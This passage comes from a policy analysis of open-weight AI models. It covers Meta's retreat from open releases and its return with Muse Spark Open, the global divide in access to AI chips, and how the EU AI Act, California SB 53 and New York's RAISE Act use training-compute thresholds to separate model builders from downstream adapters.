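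Open models push prices down, which reduces m and could leave fewer builders able to cover their costs with revenue from their models. If m fell from a half to a quarter in the first example, the market would support three builders instead of six. The survivors would probably be companies that can pay for models out of other businesses, such as Nvidia, Amazon or Meta. No study has tested this, but the Open Source Initiative warns of a related risk, that the organisations maintaining open models may lack the resources to continue because the models bring in so little revenue.

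The leading builders might also pull ahead by using their own models to develop the next ones. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. To counter it, they suggest giving outsiders quick access to the best tools. Open weights provide that access only after about half a year. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) similarly predicts that large investors in computing power will discover new capabilities first and smaller organisations will benefit later.

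### Meta's retreat and return

Downstream developers depend on a builder for a model's successor, and Meta's changes of policy show what happens when the successor doesn't arrive.

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it made open as AI approached superintelligence. By early 2026, Interconnects described Llama as neither updated nor supported. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

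Meta partly reversed course within months. It first released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and then Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Muse Spark Open is based on a closed version from August, with extra safety training. By then Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Downstream developers can therefore adapt a recent Meta model, but not its most advanced one.

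Meta's return to open weights also came with conditions (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free, but a company that sells access to it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. The Llama 3.1 licence instead excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a limit aimed at competing social networks. The new condition affects hosting companies, whose competition keeps open models cheap. Meta could use the agreements to influence what large hosts charge, which it could not do under an unrestricted licence.

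Early in 2026 the Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western ones, even without support. But people starting new projects had largely switched to other models, most of them before Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Qwen was the most common base for new derivatives by May 2025, almost a year before Muse Spark. Meta's retreat from open models therefore looks more like a response to losing its lead than the cause.

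Other builders filled much of the gap. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and by the end of the year they had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's. Most other newcomers had few downloads in Interconnects' data. American alternatives were also weak at first. Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 in Meta's own results for JobBench, a test of AI agents, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Several Chinese open models beat all three at coding. Amazon's Ergo followed in December.

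Downstream developers can manage without any one builder, as long as others keep publishing open models. If Alibaba and the other large Chinese builders all stopped at once, replacements would be much harder to find. Small developers could do little to prevent such a withdrawal.

### Which countries have AI chips

Access to chips also depends on where people live. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), listed every region where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered computing in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They divided the world into three groups:

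| Group | Countries | Best Nvidia chips available |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, Britain and India | A100 or H100, suitable for training large models |
| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | V100, from 2017, better suited to running models |
| Compute Desert | All the rest, including every low-income country | None |

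Only the United States and the Netherlands had H100s. Cloud companies put their best chips where the first large AI developers were, and developers elsewhere could send training jobs there without much loss of speed. Chips for running models are more widely spread because some applications, such as voice assistants, respond too slowly if the server is far away.

The census counts regions, not chips, and leaves out Google's TPUs and private data centres. China had 27 of the 101 regions with AI chips, slightly more than the United States, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned only 5% to 13% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world's AI computing power also grew about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, so companies added most of that capacity after the census. Epoch AI's newer figures show who owns the chips but not which country they are in,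 so they cannot show whether the Compute Desert has shrunk.

Location matters partly because a government can enforce its laws most easily on equipment inside its borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a Compute North country could require an audit before a company trains a model there, while a Compute South country could at least control which models run locally. The owner's nationality also matters, because American law lets the police demand data from an American cloud company wherever it keeps the data.

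### What open weights offer countries without chips

Open weights are most useful to these countries for adapting small models. Suppose a university wants to improve an eight-billion-parameter model's command of a local language, using 10 billion tokens of text:

6 × 8 billion × 10 billion = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations

This would take about 340 chip-hours on rented H100s and cost around $700 at $2 an hour. Eight of the V100s found in Compute South could do it in roughly two weeks at 40% of their peak speed, if each has 32 GB of memory. So computing power is a smaller obstacle than finding 10 billion tokens of good text, which many languages do not have. The university could also keep sensitive data in the country, and no foreign company could switch the model off.

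Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open, one of the largest open models, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.6 terabytes, so the pair can hold it only at about half that precision or less. At 8 bits, each computer can read the 42 billion active parameters from memory about 29 times a second, which allows roughly 30 tokens a second for one user if the machines take turns. This would suit a small research group, but a national health service would need a data centre, probably a foreign one.

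A Duke University article on the compute divide warns that countries relying on other people's infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access, and that their researchers cannot build, test or audit AI systems. Open weights help with testing and auditing, at least for models that fit on local hardware, and let a country choose among foreign hosts instead of depending on a single closed developer. They do not give it the means to train a competitive base model of its own.

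### Oversight and irreversible release

Having few builders makes some kinds of oversight easier. Frontier training needs large data centres that inspectors can find, and a regulator can get to know five companies far better than 500. A closed developer can also watch for misuse, suspend accounts and correct a fault for every user at once. But concentration also gives a few companies great power, which Korinek and Vipra think could extend from the economy into politics if AI becomes much more capable. More competition would limit that power, although it might also tempt developers to neglect safety to get ahead.

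Developers cannot recall model weights once they release them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the model would run without the safeguards of Meta's own services, and the model's licence forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure. Someone determined to get around these measures can undo the safety training with further fine-tuning and ignore the licence. Korinek and Vipra conclude that open release would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe risks, however useful it is for competition.

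Outsiders can examine open models closely and use them for defence, as Hugging Face's staff did after the 2026 break-in. But researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's weights everything it might do.

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous the best open model is when it appears and how well people have prepared for it. If open models trail closed ones by about half a year, software companies have roughly that long to find and fix the weaknesses that a new closed model can exploit. Releasing weights only after a stronger closed model is out, as Meta did, can create this delay. It also means that people who adapt the weights always start from a model the builder has already surpassed.

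## Where do laws draw the line between building and adapting?

The European Union and California use training compute to decide which builders have special legal duties, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. Downstream developers almost never use enough compute to fall under these rules. Under a separate EU test, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a builder's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

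### The EU's two thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A site that only hosts a model's files, such as Hugging Face, is not the provider. The provider's duties depend on two compute thresholds.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower threshold at 10²³ operations, roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data. The Commission normally treats a model above this threshold as "general-purpose" if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute it took to train. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright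 policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above it matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

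These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

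The EU amended the AI Act that summer, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The 10²⁵ threshold did not change, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026. The amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising products based on a model built by the same company that sells them, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

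### What open-source providers can skip

Providers of open-source models do not have to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

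To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights, describe its architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute it for free. The Commission does not require training code or data, so the exemption covers models that do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption, though. The Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use, require a separate agreement for particular commercial uses or limit the number of users. Llama 3.1's limit on monthly users disqualifies it, and Muse Spark Open's condition for large hosting companies probably disqualifies that model too. Most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which qualifies. Providers may sell optional support, but they lose the exemption if people can get the model only through a paid service.

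### The one-third rule

If a builder trains its own model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model. If someone else modifies it, that person becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change:

modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

Suppose a builder trains a model on 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. The model might have 50 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

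6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion = 3 × 10²⁴

The threshold for a downstream developer is then 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how close two kinds of project would come:

| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | 100 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| Further training on a large specialist collection | 100 billion | 3 × 10²² | 3% |
| Modification at the threshold | 3.3 trillion | 10²⁴ | 100% |

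A downstream developer reaches the threshold only by training on a third as much text as the builder did, because the number of parameters cancels out. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat small and large models alike.

At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.4 million. Some companies could afford that, but few have trillions of tokens of useful new text or any need to train on so much. Adapters and quantized copies fall even further below the threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

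A downstream developer who crosses the line has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the developer takes on the additional duties.

The threshold can be much lower when the builder keeps its compute secret. A downstream developer who doesn't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it must set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. In the example, this would cut the threshold from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², and about 110 billion tokens would be enough to reach it. This rule should rarely apply to large open-weight models, because their compute is fairly easy to estimate.

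When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the builder's service, it may be unclear who made the modification. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers who controls the weights.

The Commission reasons, in part, that a builder can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's risks. This implies that builders of systemic-risk models should plan for smaller modifications, including cheap fine-tuning that removes safety training. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

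### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The definition, quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A builder could therefore exceed the threshold by repeatedly improving one base model.

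Fine-tuning a frontier model does not by itself make someone a frontier developer. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term only to a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵ more. The total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company has used that much, so neither appears to be a frontier developer.

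Under SB 53, frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates has more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law has no exemption for open weights.

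Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded all models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but noted that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

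New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules.

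The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered some adapted models. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It also had a $5 million threshold for models made from a larger one with similar capabilities, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of covered models. California has no equivalent of the $5 million threshold.

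Both state laws could face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

This table applies the EU and California tests to several cases. It covers only duties for models. A company that sells a product built on someone else's model may have other duties under the AI Act.

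| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations | General-purpose duties, fewer if open source | None |
| Builder uses 7 × 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| Builder uses 2 × 10²⁶ | Systemic-risk duties | Frontier duties, more if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Downstream developer adds 3 × 10²² to a 3 × 10²⁴ model | None | None |
| Downstream developer adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ to the same model | General-purpose duties for the modification | None |
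| Downstream developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ to a 9 × 10²⁵ model | None under the one-third rule | None |

The last case shows a weakness in the EU's relative test. The downstream developer uses twice the compute at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission could still decide that the modification was significant, because the one-third rule is only an indicator.

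### How well the thresholds fit the evidence

California's threshold probably misses some frontier models. The best evidence is Kaplan's statement that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models, but the law's reporting duties would not cover its other models. The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of the frontier models that California's misses. Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 models, 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, is between the two thresholds.

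Even the EU's threshold can miss a model close to the frontier, such as Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Yet *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of regulated models but also leave out more of the efficient ones.

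Better training methods make any fixed compute threshold less useful. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

Secrecy is a smaller problem for regulators than for outside researchers. EU providers must report their compute to the Commission when they notify it of a systemic-risk model, even if they never publish the figure. But they may use an estimate with an error of up to 30%, so a provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a provider that did not notify the Commission should have done so.

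Compute is an even weaker guide to how much a derivative model matters. The gains between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet came almost entirely from work after pretraining, and a skilled downstream developer could use similar methods on open weights. Removing a model's safety training can take far less compute and may do more harm.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one, creates a similar gap. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the new model's total. The developer has to count the compute used to generate private training data, including any data it discards, but that amount can be tiny compared with the compute used to train the stronger model.

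### Why regulators still use compute

The Commission considers it impractical to list all the capabilities that would make a model general-purpose. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Most builders can estimate it fairly easily, and they can do so before training begins because they have to reserve the chips. This gives them time to prepare and lets regulators ask for precautions before a risky model exists.

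*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Newsom convened, adds that data-centre operators may be able to verify how much compute a builder used. But it warns that this figure is a poor guide to how people will use a model and leaves out the extra computation that some models use when answering requests. The group recommends using a compute threshold, if at all, as an easy first filter for models that may deserve closer examination.

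*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, is more favourable and calls such thresholds one of the best options currently available. In comments on the California working group's draft, LawAI also preferred compute to tests of a company's size, but stressed that governments must be able to update any threshold quickly. The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them.

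Compute is a reasonable first filter for finding new base models from large builders. It is much less suitable for finding dangerous derivatives, since a modification that used little compute may still be harmful.

### Alternatives to compute

Capability tests come closest to measuring danger directly. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could test whether a model can carry them out, regardless of who trained it or how. This would identify a powerful derivative even if it was trained with little compute. But developers can run the full tests only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Regulators also couldn't practically test every derivative on Hugging Face, so they would still need a way to choose which to examine.

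**Revenue or staff numbers** are easy to check but a poor guide to risk. The working group points out that DeepSeek was a small company when it built highly influential models, while a huge firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. California avoids covering such firms by applying its revenue test only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. A small company with a very capable model is still exempt from the stricter duties, though it may be less able to afford them.

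**The number of users** shows how many people a faulty model could affect. The EU already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. When the Commission decides whether an AI model poses a systemic risk, it can consider the model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. These numbers are available only after release, and the builder of an open-weight model cannot count people who run it on their own computers. The working group suggests that sites hosting models for download, and companies running them for customers, could publish regular usage reports instead.
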